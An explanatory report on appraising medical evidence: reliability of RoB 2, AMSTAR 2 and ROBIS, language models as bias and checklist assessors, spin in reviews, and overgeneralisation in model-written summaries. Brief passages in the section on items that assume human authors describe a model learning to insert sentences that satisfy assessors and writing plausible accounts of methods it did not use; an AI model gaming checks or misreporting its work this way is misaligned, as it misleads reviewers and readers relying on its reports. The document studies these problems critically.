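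Written instructions for the particular review can help assessors agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tested this on a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Without instructions, four assessors reached an overall kappa of −0.15 on five trials, which means their agreement was worse than chance. They then wrote a guide to answering the signalling questions for this condition and treatment. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Practice and the guide together took about 40 hours. With only 16 trials, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and some of it may have come from practice.

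Reviewers also misapply the tool. In another study, Minozzi (2022) reports that many reviews made one judgement for each study instead of one for each outcome. In the herbal extract trial, a single judgement would give the automated virus test the same high-risk rating as the diaries.

Teams also disagreed when they used Cochrane's original tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* examined 109 physical therapy trials assessed with that tool and found a kappa of 0.02 between the overall judgements of the review authors and those of outside assessors. Agreement was much better, at 0.62, on whether the researchers had generated a random sequence, which is closer to a plain fact.

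### How well language models do it

The best-known early result comes from *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), which had ChatGPT and Claude assess 30 trials in 2023 and compared their judgements with those of three experts. ChatGPT was correct 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%, and each took little more than a minute per trial. However, both did poorly on missing data and selective reporting, where their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were below 0.50. The study also used a modified version of the original Cochrane tool. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* reports that this version relies on explicit text extraction and that later tests with RoB 2 gave worse results.

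In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 trials that reviewers had assessed with RoB 2 for meta-analyses in leading medical journals. They ran each model twice, using a prompt adapted from the 2024 study.

| Model | Kappa with published judgements | Kappa between its own two runs | Share of high-risk results it identified |
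|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 5% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 20% |

None of the figures in the first column is clearly better than chance. Gemini agreed most closely with the published judgements but missed nearly all the high-risk results, so kappa alone is a poor guide to which model would identify a weak trial. On another 100 trials, which Cochrane reviewers had assessed with the original tool, the four models had kappas of 0.27 to 0.39.

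Nyrhi and colleagues report that agreement between human assessors using RoB 2 is typically only 0.15 to 0.20, so some of the apparent error may lie in the published judgements. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* supports this, as the joint judgements of three experienced reviewers on 46 trials differed significantly from Cochrane's. Even a perfect assessor would score badly against an inconsistent standard. This explains some of the models' low scores, but it doesn't show that their judgements are sound, and the inconsistency of the models' own judgements is a separate problem.

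The evidence also lags well behind the technology. Nyrhi and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2025. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) was published in September 2026, but its tests ended in February 2025. Newer models may do considerably better. Developers have not waited for proof, though. Cruz and colleagues describe meta-pipe, a system that runs from the literature search to a GRADE rating and a finished manuscript, but they report no validation data.

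A more cautious design would use the model only for the parts that need reading. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool in which a model drafts an answer to each signalling question and shows the supporting passages, and a person accepts or corrects it. Ordinary software could then apply the algorithm. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic* (2026) includes a test in which a model derives the overall judgement from the five domain judgements. Except when several domains raise some concerns, this step follows a fixed rule and doesn't need a language model.

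### A weak study and a strong one side by side

An AI answer might say "some trials found that the extract shortened colds, while others found no effect", with one link for each claim. Both citations are accurate, but the evidence behind them looks equally strong. A short disclosure would correct that impression.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, no placebo | Randomised, with placebo |
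| Size | 50 patients | 300 patients |
| Funding | The extract's manufacturer | A public research council |
| Main flaw | Patients knew their treatment and timed their own colds | 8% of patients dropped out |

This is much less than a full assessment, which at 28 minutes per outcome would take a person more than nine hours for 20 trials. It also includes trial size and funding, which RoB 2 leaves out. Size affects how far chance could explain a result, which is a different problem from bias. Funding is associated with trial results, but Sterne and colleagues omitted it because they expected it to act through the five domains. An assistant that hasn't assessed all five may miss a sponsor's influence, so it should name the sponsor.

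The assistant should state a study's main flaw as a fact, such as "there was no placebo", rather than as a grade, such as "high risk". Readers can check the fact in the paper, whereas a model's grade is hard to check and, on the evidence so far, unreliable. Many readers will not know why a missing placebo matters, so the assistant should add a brief explanation, such as "which could make the extract look better than it is".

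An assistant that had read only a paper's abstract would probably have to answer "no information" to all three questions about randomisation, and the algorithm would propose a judgement of "some concerns". A full paper that omitted the same details would get the same judgement. Some flaws don't appear in the paper at all. Moher (2026), in *Assessing Quality, Transparency, and Reporting of Individual Studies*, cites a sample of 292 trials in which 41% of publications had primary outcomes that differed from those in the latest registry entry. He also recommends checking included studies against a database of retracted papers, which an AI system could do automatically.

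### Reports and news items

Assistants often cite company reports, government pages and news items, which tools like RoB 2 were not designed for, but many of these pages describe a study that reviewers could assess. A news item about the herbal extract is a second-hand account of a trial, so the assistant should find the trial and describe its design, size, funding and main flaw. If it can't, it should say that it has seen only press coverage. RoB 2 assessors themselves may draw on unpublished theses, registry entries and regulatory documents, because they are judging the trial's result, not the document that describes it.

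The objection is stronger for sources with no study behind them, such as an expert's opinion or a company's claim about its own product. RoB 2 can't assess these, and forcing them into its categories would give a false impression of rigour. The shorter disclosure still works, because it doesn't require a grade. For a press release without data, readers would learn most of what they need to know from "statement by the manufacturer, no study cited".

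## Can a checklist tell a sound review from an unsound one?

Reviewers use tools such as RoB 2 to judge the studies in a review, and many readers need a similar way to judge the finished review. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025) cite their own 2022 survey, in which about 40% of health decision-makers struggled to choose between the many reviews on a topic. The Cochrane handbook endorses two tools for assessing reviews, AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS.

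### The sixteen items of AMSTAR 2

*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) revised an 11-item tool from 2007. It covers reviews of healthcare treatments that include randomised studies, non-randomised studies or both. Assessors answer 16 questions with yes, no or, for some questions, "partial yes".

| Item | What assessors ask about the review | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the question cover population, treatment, comparison and outcome? | |
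| 2 | Did the reviewers fix their methods in advance and justify any departures? | Yes |
| 3 | Did they explain their choice of study designs? | |
| 4 | Was the search comprehensive? | Yes |
| 5 | Did two people select the studies? | |
| 6 | Did two people extract the data? | |
| 7 | Did they list the excluded studies and justify each exclusion? | Yes |
| 8 | Did they describe the included studies in enough detail? | |
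| 9 | Did they assess risk of bias in a satisfactory way? | Yes |
| 10 | Did they say who funded the included studies? | |
| 11 | Did they use suitable methods for any meta-analysis? | Yes |
| 12 | Did they examine how risk of bias affected the combined result? | |
| 13 | Did they take risk of bias into account in their conclusions? | Yes |
| 14 | Did they explain differences between the studies' results? | |
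| 15 | Did they investigate publication bias, if they pooled results? | Yes |
| 16 | Did they declare their own funding and conflicts of interest? | |

AMSTAR 2 is meant for judging how reviewers worked, but the answer to an item is "no" if the review gives no information on it. A team that had two people select the studies but forgot to report it would therefore fail item 5. This rule makes AMSTAR 2 partly a test of how well reviewers reported their work.

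The overall rating depends mainly on the seven critical items.

| Rating | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| High | No critical flaw and at most one other weakness |
| Moderate | No critical flaw but more than one other weakness |
| Low | One critical flaw |
| Critically low | More than one critical flaw |

Shea and colleagues describe this scheme as advisory, and assessors may choose different critical items before they start. In a review of side effects, for example, leaving out non-randomised studies (item 3) might be a critical flaw. If a team pools the trials of an established research collaboration, the search may matter less because the trials are already known. Assessors can stop counting a flaw as critical if the review's authors supply the missing information.

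### The phases of ROBIS

Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016) developed ROBIS, which has three phases. In the optional first phase, assessors check whether the review's question matches their own. In the second, they look for problems in four domains, using signalling questions with the same five possible answers as in RoB 2.

| Domain | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Study eligibility criteria | The reviewers changed their criteria along the way, or chose criteria that don't suit the question |
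| Identification and selection of studies | The review leaves out eligible studies |
| Data collection and study appraisal | The reviewers made errors in extracting data or did not assess the studies properly |
| Synthesis and findings | The reviewers combined results badly or ignored bias in the studies |

In the third phase, assessors judge whether the review as a whole is at low, high or unclear risk of bias. They consider whether the reviewers dealt with any problems when interpreting their results. A review can therefore be at low risk even if every study in it is at high risk, as long as its conclusions reflect that. The same can apply to a flaw in the review's own methods. AMSTAR 2 has no equivalent step, so a missing protocol remains a critical flaw even if the reviewers discuss it openly.

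Lunny and colleagues compared AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS item by item. Three AMSTAR 2 items have no counterpart in ROBIS: the list of excluded studies, the funding of the included studies, and the reviewers' own conflicts of interest. Nine of the 24 ROBIS items have no close counterpart in AMSTAR 2, including those on search restrictions, planned analyses that the reviewers didn't report, and spin in the conclusions. ROBIS also applies to reviews of diagnosis, prognosis and the causes of disease. Another comparison, *Similarities, reliability and gaps in assessing the quality of conduct*, found that 11 of 37 items did not match.

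Neither tool requires assessors to repeat the search. Assessors judge the reviewers' methods, which is not quite the same as judging whether the review's answer is right.

### One AI answer under both tools

Suppose a user asks about the herbal extract from the earlier example, and this time the assistant searches well. It gives dated queries for two medical databases and a trial register, and it finds all ten trials. It describes each one, reports that four small trials found a one-day benefit while six larger trials found none, and concludes that the extract probably does little. It doesn't write a protocol, list exclusions, assess risk of bias or pool the results.

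| Critical item | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol | No | No plan dated before the search |
| 4. Search | Yes | Suitable sources, with full queries |
| 7. Exclusions | No | No list |
| 9. Risk of bias | No | No assessment |
| 11. Meta-analysis methods | Does not apply | No meta-analysis |
| 13. Bias in the conclusions | No | No mention that the small trials had no placebo |
| 15. Publication bias | Does not apply | No meta-analysis |

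That makes four critical flaws, and two are enough for a rating of critically low. According to Shea and colleagues, nobody should rely on such a review for an accurate and comprehensive summary. Yet this answer found every trial and reached the right conclusion. The original answer, which cited only the four small trials, would fail item 4 in addition to these and get the same rating. Only the results for individual items distinguish the good search from the bad one.

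The rating also responds slowly to improvement. Suppose the developer fixes one flaw at a time.

| Cumulative additions | Critical flaws left | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Critically low |
| A protocol | 3 | Critically low |
| A list of exclusions | 2 | Critically low |
| A risk-of-bias assessment | 1 | Low |
| Conclusions that take bias into account | 0 | Moderate at best |

The first two additions would help readers a lot but wouldn't change the rating. Even with all four, the answer would have several smaller weaknesses, because a single model selected the studies and extracted the data, and the answer doesn't say who funded the trials. Assessors may lower a moderate rating to low when there are several such weaknesses.

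Assessors using ROBIS would have no concerns about the search. But they couldn't tell whether the assistant had set its criteria in advance, and nobody checked its selection. The missing risk-of-bias assessment would count against the review in the third domain, and probably in the fourth. Since the answer acknowledges none of this, they would almost certainly rate the review at high risk of bias. A paragraph explaining that the small trials had no placebo, and that the conclusion therefore relies on the larger ones, would count in its favour in the final phase, but probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

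The fourth domain may be especially hard to apply to everyday AI answers, which often describe studies without pooling them. All three raters in *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* found this domain particularly difficult to complete for reviews without a meta-analysis.

### Most reviews get the lowest rating

Lunny and colleagues applied AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS to 200 published reviews. Using AMSTAR 2, they rated confidence in the results as critically low for 125 reviews (62.5%). Using ROBIS, they rated 162 (81%) at high risk of bias. The results for Cochrane reviews were very different from those for the other reviews.

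| AMSTAR 2 rating | Cochrane reviews | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 1 |
| Moderate | 14 | 1 |
| Low or critically low | 16 | 130 |
| Total | 68 | 132 |

Cochrane reviews were in the top half of the scale and other reviews in the bottom half, with only 18 exceptions among the 200. This may be fair, since Cochrane has strict editorial standards, but the rating gives almost no help to someone choosing between two reviews from other journals.

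Missing documents explain much of the result. Only 14.1% of non-Cochrane reviews with a meta-analysis passed item 2, on the protocol, whereas all such Cochrane reviews did. Most of the 200 reviews also reported too little to pass item 7, on exclusions, and item 13, on the role of bias in the conclusions. In *Evaluation of Digital Interventions for Physical Activity Promotion*, a plan for a review of reviews, assessors will check items 2 and 7 first, because a review that fails both is already rated critically low. This saves time, but a review can get the lowest rating before anyone has looked at its search or its results.

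The sample of 200 isn't typical. It includes extra Cochrane reviews, and other studies have found an even larger share of poor ratings. But 85% of the reviews appeared by the end of 2017, the year Shea and colleagues published AMSTAR 2, so few of their authors could have written with it in mind. Also, 54 of the 200 were epidemiological reviews, which AMSTAR 2 was not designed for. More recent reviews of treatments may do better.

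The AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS ratings conflicted for 18 reviews (9%). The totals imply that 17 of these had a high or moderate AMSTAR 2 rating but a high risk of bias according to ROBIS. Lunny and colleagues attribute the conflicts to the items that the tools don't share.

An AI-written review with a critically low rating would be in the same category as most published reviews. To show how its system compares with human reviewers, a developer would need to publish the answers to all 16 items for AI-written and human reviews of the same questions.

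### How far assessors agree, and how long they take

Shea and colleagues had three pairs of raters apply AMSTAR 2 to 54 reviews. Of the 50 kappa values they calculated, 46 showed at least moderate agreement. Raters who had helped develop the tool agreed no better than experienced outsiders.

Agreement on the overall rating can be much lower. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* cites a study in which four raters assessed 30 reviews. Kappa was 0.30 for the overall AMSTAR 2 rating and 0.28 for the overall ROBIS judgement. One reason may be that small disagreements accumulate. If two assessors agreed on each of the seven critical items 90% of the time, and agreement on each item was independent of the rest, they would agree on all seven for only 48% of reviews ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). Their overall ratings could still match, but a single different answer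 can change a review's rating from moderate to low.

In a pilot of ROBIS, two reviewers agreed on 26 of 40 ratings. They disagreed on two of the 20 ratings for the four Cochrane reviews and on 12 of the 20 for the four other reviews. Whiting and colleagues suggest that the Cochrane reviews may have been easier to judge because they reported more detail. Some disagreements arose because the reviewers treated missing information differently.

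Lunny and colleagues got better results, with more than 70% agreement on three-quarters of the items. They had written extra rules for interpreting the questions, trained their volunteers, and required a quotation from the review to support each answer. However, their figure includes agreement by chance, and they describe it as an upper bound on what most users could expect. Assessors agreed least on whether a search was comprehensive and used appropriate sources, which is probably the most important item for an AI answer.

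The assessments also take time. Raters in the original AMSTAR 2 study needed 15 to 32 minutes per review. In the study by Lunny and colleagues, the median was 51 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and 64 for ROBIS. None of these figures includes the time to read the review. Good practice calls for two assessors, so at the second study's median, AMSTAR 2 would take about an hour and 40 minutes of work per review, plus time to settle any disagreements. That is reasonable for a review that will inform a national guideline, but few people could take that long to check an answer that an AI system wrote in five minutes.

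### Total scores and other misuses

Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding up the answers to get a score. *How is AMSTAR applied by authors* found 247 studies that had used the original tool by October 2016. Of these, 200 (81%) calculated a score and 57 (23%) modified the tool.

A score can be misleading when, for example, one review passes every item except the protocol and the list of exclusions, while another passes only the seven critical items.

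| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Critical flaws | 2 | 0 |
| AMSTAR 2 rating | Critically low | Moderate, or low at the assessors' discretion |

The first review is well ahead on the score but last on the AMSTAR 2 rating. The rating's order isn't obviously better here, since the second review has nine weaknesses. But a reader who saw only one result would be badly misled about the other.

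Similar habits persist in the use of AMSTAR 2. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of nature-based interventions* plans to rate reviews by their total score. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, assessors counted two "partly yes" answers as one "yes", which is not part of the published scheme. These two cases don't show how common such changes are, but they do mean that two papers can report AMSTAR 2 ratings using different rules.

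### Language models as assessors

A language model can complete a checklist in well under a minute, so editors and developers have reason to try one. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which PRISMA items a review had reported, comparing their answers with those agreed on by pairs of human investigators. One model, Qwen3-Max, had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3% on 120 rehabilitation reviews.

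In this study, a "positive" is an item that the review reported. Sensitivity is therefore the share of reported items that the model marked as reported, and specificity is the share of missing items that it marked as missing. Specificity is the more useful measure for an editor checking for omissions, and Qwen3-Max failed to detect about half of them.

The researchers checked each review for 53 points, 41 in the main text and 12 in the abstract. A typical review reported about 33 and omitted 20. The table shows roughly what an editor could expect from Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 for such a manuscript. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%.

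| | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing items that the model flags | 10 | 17 |
| Missing items that it overlooks | 10 | 3 |
| Reported items that it wrongly flags as missing | 2 | 8 |

Qwen3-Max would give the editor about 12 flags, ten of them correct, but it would miss another ten omissions, which checking the flags would not reveal. GPT-5 would miss only three. It would raise more false alarms, but the editor could settle those by looking at the manuscript. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that high-sensitivity models may be preferable for initial screening. For an editor looking for omissions, a model like GPT-5 seems the better choice, though its figures come from only ten reviews in emergency medicine.

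Qwen3-Max's errors were concentrated in certain items. It marked the item as present in all 92 reviews that failed to explain how they tabulated or displayed their results, and in all 68 that did not properly define their outcomes. But it made this mistake in only two of the 77 reviews that gave no results on the certainty of the evidence. Reviewers who rate certainty usually name GRADE, so a model can look for the word, while deciding whether a definition is complete enough takes more judgement.

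The model also missed 33 of the 62 search strategies that reviewers had reported. It did better at checking whether reviews had accounted for excluded studies, but it still passed 23 of the 101 that had not.

Ten models averaged about 79% accuracy when given the checklist and 45% without it. The checklist's format made little difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more accurate.

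Two other studies come closer to AMSTAR 2. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the original AMSTAR. Combining the ratings of several models gave an accuracy of 74% to 89%, but left between 6% and 84% of the decisions to a person. Pairing one human rater with a model gave 91% to 95% and left about 30% of the decisions to another person. The models alone did worse than people, so their most promising use was to replace some of the second rater's work.

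Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, compared human AMSTAR 2 ratings with those of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They measured agreement with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the three raters (one human and two models) who gave answer $j$. Entropy is 0 if all three agree, about 0.92 if one differs from the other two, and about 1.58 if all three differ. The average for AMSTAR 2 was 0.70, the worst of the four tools in the study, which Zhou and Hu call "moderately high" consistency. That description is generous. An average of 0.70 means that the three raters failed to agree on somewhere between 44% and 76% of the items, depending on how many were three-way splits.

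The prompt may be partly to blame, because it allowed the answers "not applicable" and "insufficient information", which Shea and colleagues had deliberately removed, and left out "partial yes". The models were much faster than people, though, averaging 33 seconds per article across all four tools, compared with 26 minutes.

Neither study tested ROBIS, which often requires knowledge of both the subject and review methods. Lunny and colleagues are developing an AI tool to assess the quality of reviews. They require assessors to support each answer with a quotation. This rule would suit a model too, because a person could quickly check whether the quotation was there and justified the answer.

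### Items that assume human authors

Most AMSTAR 2 items apply unchanged to an AI-written review, because an assessor can judge a search or a list of exclusions regardless of who produced it. A few items assume a team of people and would need substitutes.

| Item | What it assumes | What could replace it for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol | Authors who can register a plan months ahead | A plan that the software stores with a timestamp before the first query |
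| 5 and 6. Duplicate selection and extraction | Two people who work independently | The system's measured error rates, and a person's check of a sample of its decisions |
| 16. Conflicts of interest | Authors who can declare their own interests | The developer's commercial interests, and any instructions from the company that offers the assistant |

Items 5 and 6 of AMSTAR 2 would be the easiest to pass without any real benefit. A developer could run the same model twice and claim duplicate selection, although the second run would repeat most of the first one's mistakes. Error rates are more informative if the developer measures them on similar questions. In February 2026, Moher, who co-wrote AMSTAR 2, called for standards on AI in systematic reviews. He wants a person to remain involved and wants review teams to report suitable metrics on their use of AI.

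If a human team forgot to mention its protocol, an assessor can write to the team and ask for it. A model asked the same question a week later may have no record of what it did and can still produce a plausible reply, so the assessor would need the retrieval log instead.

Assessors would also have to be more careful about accepting statements in the text. Shea and colleagues warn that good reporting may reflect clear writing more than how the review was conducted. This is a greater problem with language models, which write fluently about methods whether or not they used them. A model trained to pass the checklist could also learn to add whatever sentences assessors look for. For item 5, an assessor normally accepts a statement that two reviewers selected the studies independently. In an AI-written review, the assessor should ask to see both sets of decisions.

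## Can a fully reported review still mislead its readers?

A team can follow its protocol, publish its searches, list its exclusions and assess every trial for bias, then write a conclusion that its own results don't support. Researchers use the term spin for reporting that makes findings look stronger or more favourable than the results justify, which can be unintentional. *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) lists the forms spin takes in reviews of treatments. Its definition covers only overstated benefits and understated harms, so it excludes reviews that unfairly dismiss a good treatment.

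They found 39 types, 13 of them specific to systematic reviews, and sorted them into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. They invited 476 members of Cochrane to rank the 21 types that can occur in a title or abstract, and analysed the 122 usable responses. The table gives the seven types ranked most severe, with examples from an imaginary review of the ten herbal extract trials.

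| Rank | Type of spin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conclusion recommends a practice that the findings don't support | "Doctors should offer the extract to patients with colds" |
| 2 | The title suggests an unsupported benefit | "Herbal extract for faster recovery from colds: a systematic review" |
| 3 | The abstract selects or overemphasises favourable results on efficacy | It gives the one-day benefit in the four small trials but not the average over all ten |
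| 4 | The conclusion claims safety from a non-significant result with a wide confidence interval | "The extract is safe", when the relative risk of serious side effects was 1.5 (0.4 to 5.6) |
| 5 | The conclusion claims a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the studies | "The extract works", on the strength of trials without a placebo |
| 6 | The abstract selects or overemphasises favourable results on harms | It says that headaches were no more common but leaves out an increase in rashes |
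| 7 | The conclusion applies the findings to a different treatment | The review covered several extracts, and the conclusion recommends one brand |

The ranking reflects what experts expect to mislead readers, since nobody in the survey measured the effect on readers.

For the fourth type, Yavchitz and colleagues cite a 2001 review of albumin, a blood protein given to seriously ill patients. The reviewers concluded that albumin was safe. The pooled relative risk of death was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with anything from 5% fewer deaths to 28% more. The review reported those numbers, but a reader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed them. Cochrane reviews can have similar problems. The abstract of a 2014 review on monitoring patients under anaesthesia didn't mention that only eight of its 36 trials had contributed to the main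 meta-analysis.

### How common is spin in reviews?

Estimates of how common spin is vary widely between fields. *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, a study of reviews of robot-assisted knee surgery, found spin in 12 of 16 abstracts (75%). The most common type, the third in the table, appeared in ten abstracts. In *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, the same type appeared in 1.8% of abstracts, and none had an unsupported recommendation or a misleading title.

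Surgeons may write more enthusiastic abstracts than neurologists, but the assessors may also have applied different standards, because judging spin is subjective. *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, a study of dental reviews, tried to reduce the subjectivity by calling a confidence interval wide only if its ends were more than 1.0 apart. The albumin review's main interval spans 0.33, so it isn't wide by that rule, and the review's safety claim would not count as the fourth type of spin.

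Samples are often too small to show whether reviews that follow PRISMA, or score well on AMSTAR 2, contain less spin. The knee surgery study found no review characteristic significantly associated with spin, but notes that its sample of 16 reviews gave it little statistical power. Suppose that eight of the 16 had followed PRISMA, and that all four abstracts without spin were among those eight. Spin would then affect half of one group and all of the other, yet a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A study of this size could therefore miss even a very strong association.

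Complete reporting may be only weakly linked to sound interpretation. Yavchitz and colleagues, two of whom helped develop PRISMA, wrote that its 2009 version gave limited guidance on interpreting results, and the 2020 version still has only one item on the discussion. Page and colleagues found that at least a third of their sample of 300 reviews from 2014 had no conclusion in the abstract that took the limitations of the studies into account. AMSTAR 2, unlike ROBIS, has no item on spin.

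### Does spin change what readers believe?

The best-known experiment is *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), by Boutron, Altman and colleagues. They took published abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one original or rewritten abstract and rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some may have noticed that something was wrong.

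Spin had a larger effect on patients and caregivers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* (2019), Boutron and colleagues had them read news stories about drug studies, with and without spin.

| Kind of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical, before any test in people | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
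| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Late-stage randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The last difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording.

A more recent experiment was inconclusive. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) randomised 190 clinicians and clinical researchers to abstracts about treatments for depression. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment 0.53 points higher, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 1.07. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the hypotheses of an effect and no effect predict the data, was 1.8, so the results barely favoured either. Recruitment was also poor, with 190 participants from 6,794 invitations. The result doesn't contradict the cancer experiment, because each study's interval includes the other's estimate.

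All these experiments used reports of single studies. Spin in the abstract of a systematic review could mislead readers more, because they expect a review to have corrected for individual authors' enthusiasm, but this is a guess.

Some readers would misinterpret a review even without spin. Yavchitz and colleagues describe a study in which hospital practitioners and final-year medical students had to choose an appropriate conclusion for the abstracts of four Cochrane reviews. Most got the direction of the effect or the strength of the evidence wrong. Leaving readers to draw their own conclusions from well-reported results is therefore not a safe alternative.

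### Misleading answers without any spin

A review can mislead even when its conclusion matches its results. Suppose a team asks whether a herbal extract shortens colds compared with no treatment. It registers that question, searches thoroughly and finds all ten trials of the extract. The six larger trials used a placebo, so the team excludes them and lists each one with the reason "wrong comparison". The review then correctly reports that, in the four small trials that remain, the extract shortened colds by a day compared with no treatment.

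The numbers in the flow diagram would add up, and the list of exclusions would be complete. But most people who read the review want to know whether the extract works, and for them the excluded trials are the better evidence. A narrow question can be useful, since a health service may need to know exactly how a treatment compares with what it offers now. But readers are misled when they take the answer to the narrow question as the answer to the broad one.

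Eligibility rules can have the same effect. Admitting only published trials is a clear rule that anyone can apply, but in the ovarian cancer example from the first section, it turned an uncertain result into a significant one. The list of exclusions helps only a little, because it normally gives the reason for excluding each study but not its result. Reviewers could add a column of results for the studies that nearly qualified. Readers would then see if, say, six excluded trials had all found no difference.

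Pooling can hide a disagreement between studies. Suppose trials of a blood pressure drug included 1,000 patients with severe hypertension and 1,000 with mild hypertension.

| Patients | Strokes prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Severe hypertension | 12 |
| Mild hypertension | −4 |
| Both groups pooled | 4 |

The pooled figure, $(12 - 4)/2 = 4$, is correct but describes neither group. A reader with mild hypertension would expect a small benefit from a drug that, in these trials, was followed by more strokes among such patients. Reviewers who follow PRISMA would report how much the results varied, but if the abstract gives only the average, most readers won't see that warning.

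### Similar results, opposite conclusions

Two teams can also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. In 2001 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche reviewed trials that compared placebos with no treatment, and concluded that there was little evidence that placebos had powerful effects. Bruce Wampold and colleagues reanalysed such trials and concluded in 2005 that the placebo was powerful. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche replied in 2007 that the new results were similar to their own and that the difference came from spin in the Wampold team's conclusion.

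They were defending their own work, and Hróbjartsson later helped to write the classification of spin, so their account is not neutral. But if they were right that the results were similar, a better search or a fuller list of exclusions could not have settled the dispute, because no fixed threshold separates a powerful effect from a weak one. Even if both teams had reported their methods perfectly, a reader who saw only one abstract could still have misjudged how settled the question was.

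Readers are more likely to meet such conflicts as reviews multiply. Page and colleagues estimated that MEDLINE was adding more than 8,000 systematic reviews a year by 2014, roughly three times the rate of a decade earlier. John Ioannidis, a co-author of the guidance by Kolaski and colleagues, argued in 2016 that the large majority might be unnecessary, misleading or affected by conflicts of interest. Repeating a review can still be useful, because a second review can catch the first one's mistakes and evidence needs updating, although only 31 of the 300 reviews in the 2014 sample were updates and Cochrane had produced 25 of those. Repetition does more harm when someone with a preferred answer can pick the review that best supports it. An AI assistant that cites whichever review ranks first in its search results may do the same by accident.

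### Summaries that claim more than the study

Language models add another step at which a conclusion can grow. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- a finding about particular participants becomes a statement about a whole category of people or things
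- a result in the past tense becomes a general truth in the present tense
- a description becomes a recommendation

One trial found that a diabetes drug, at two specified weekly doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses and the duration, and added a general claim of safety.

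The researchers counted how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had at least one of these broad conclusions. Twenty of the original abstracts had at least one. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
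| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds rise faster than probabilities when an event is common. They also report that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times more likely to generalise than the original abstracts, although 89 of its summaries did so compared with 20 of the abstracts, about four and a half times as many.

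They also recommend Claude for summarising science, since its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak, because it produced 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant.

Some of the changes they counted would not mislead anyone. Turning "was associated with" into "is associated with" is often harmless, and the researchers did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader claims. But a user who asked only for a summary gets a claim that has no basis in the text.

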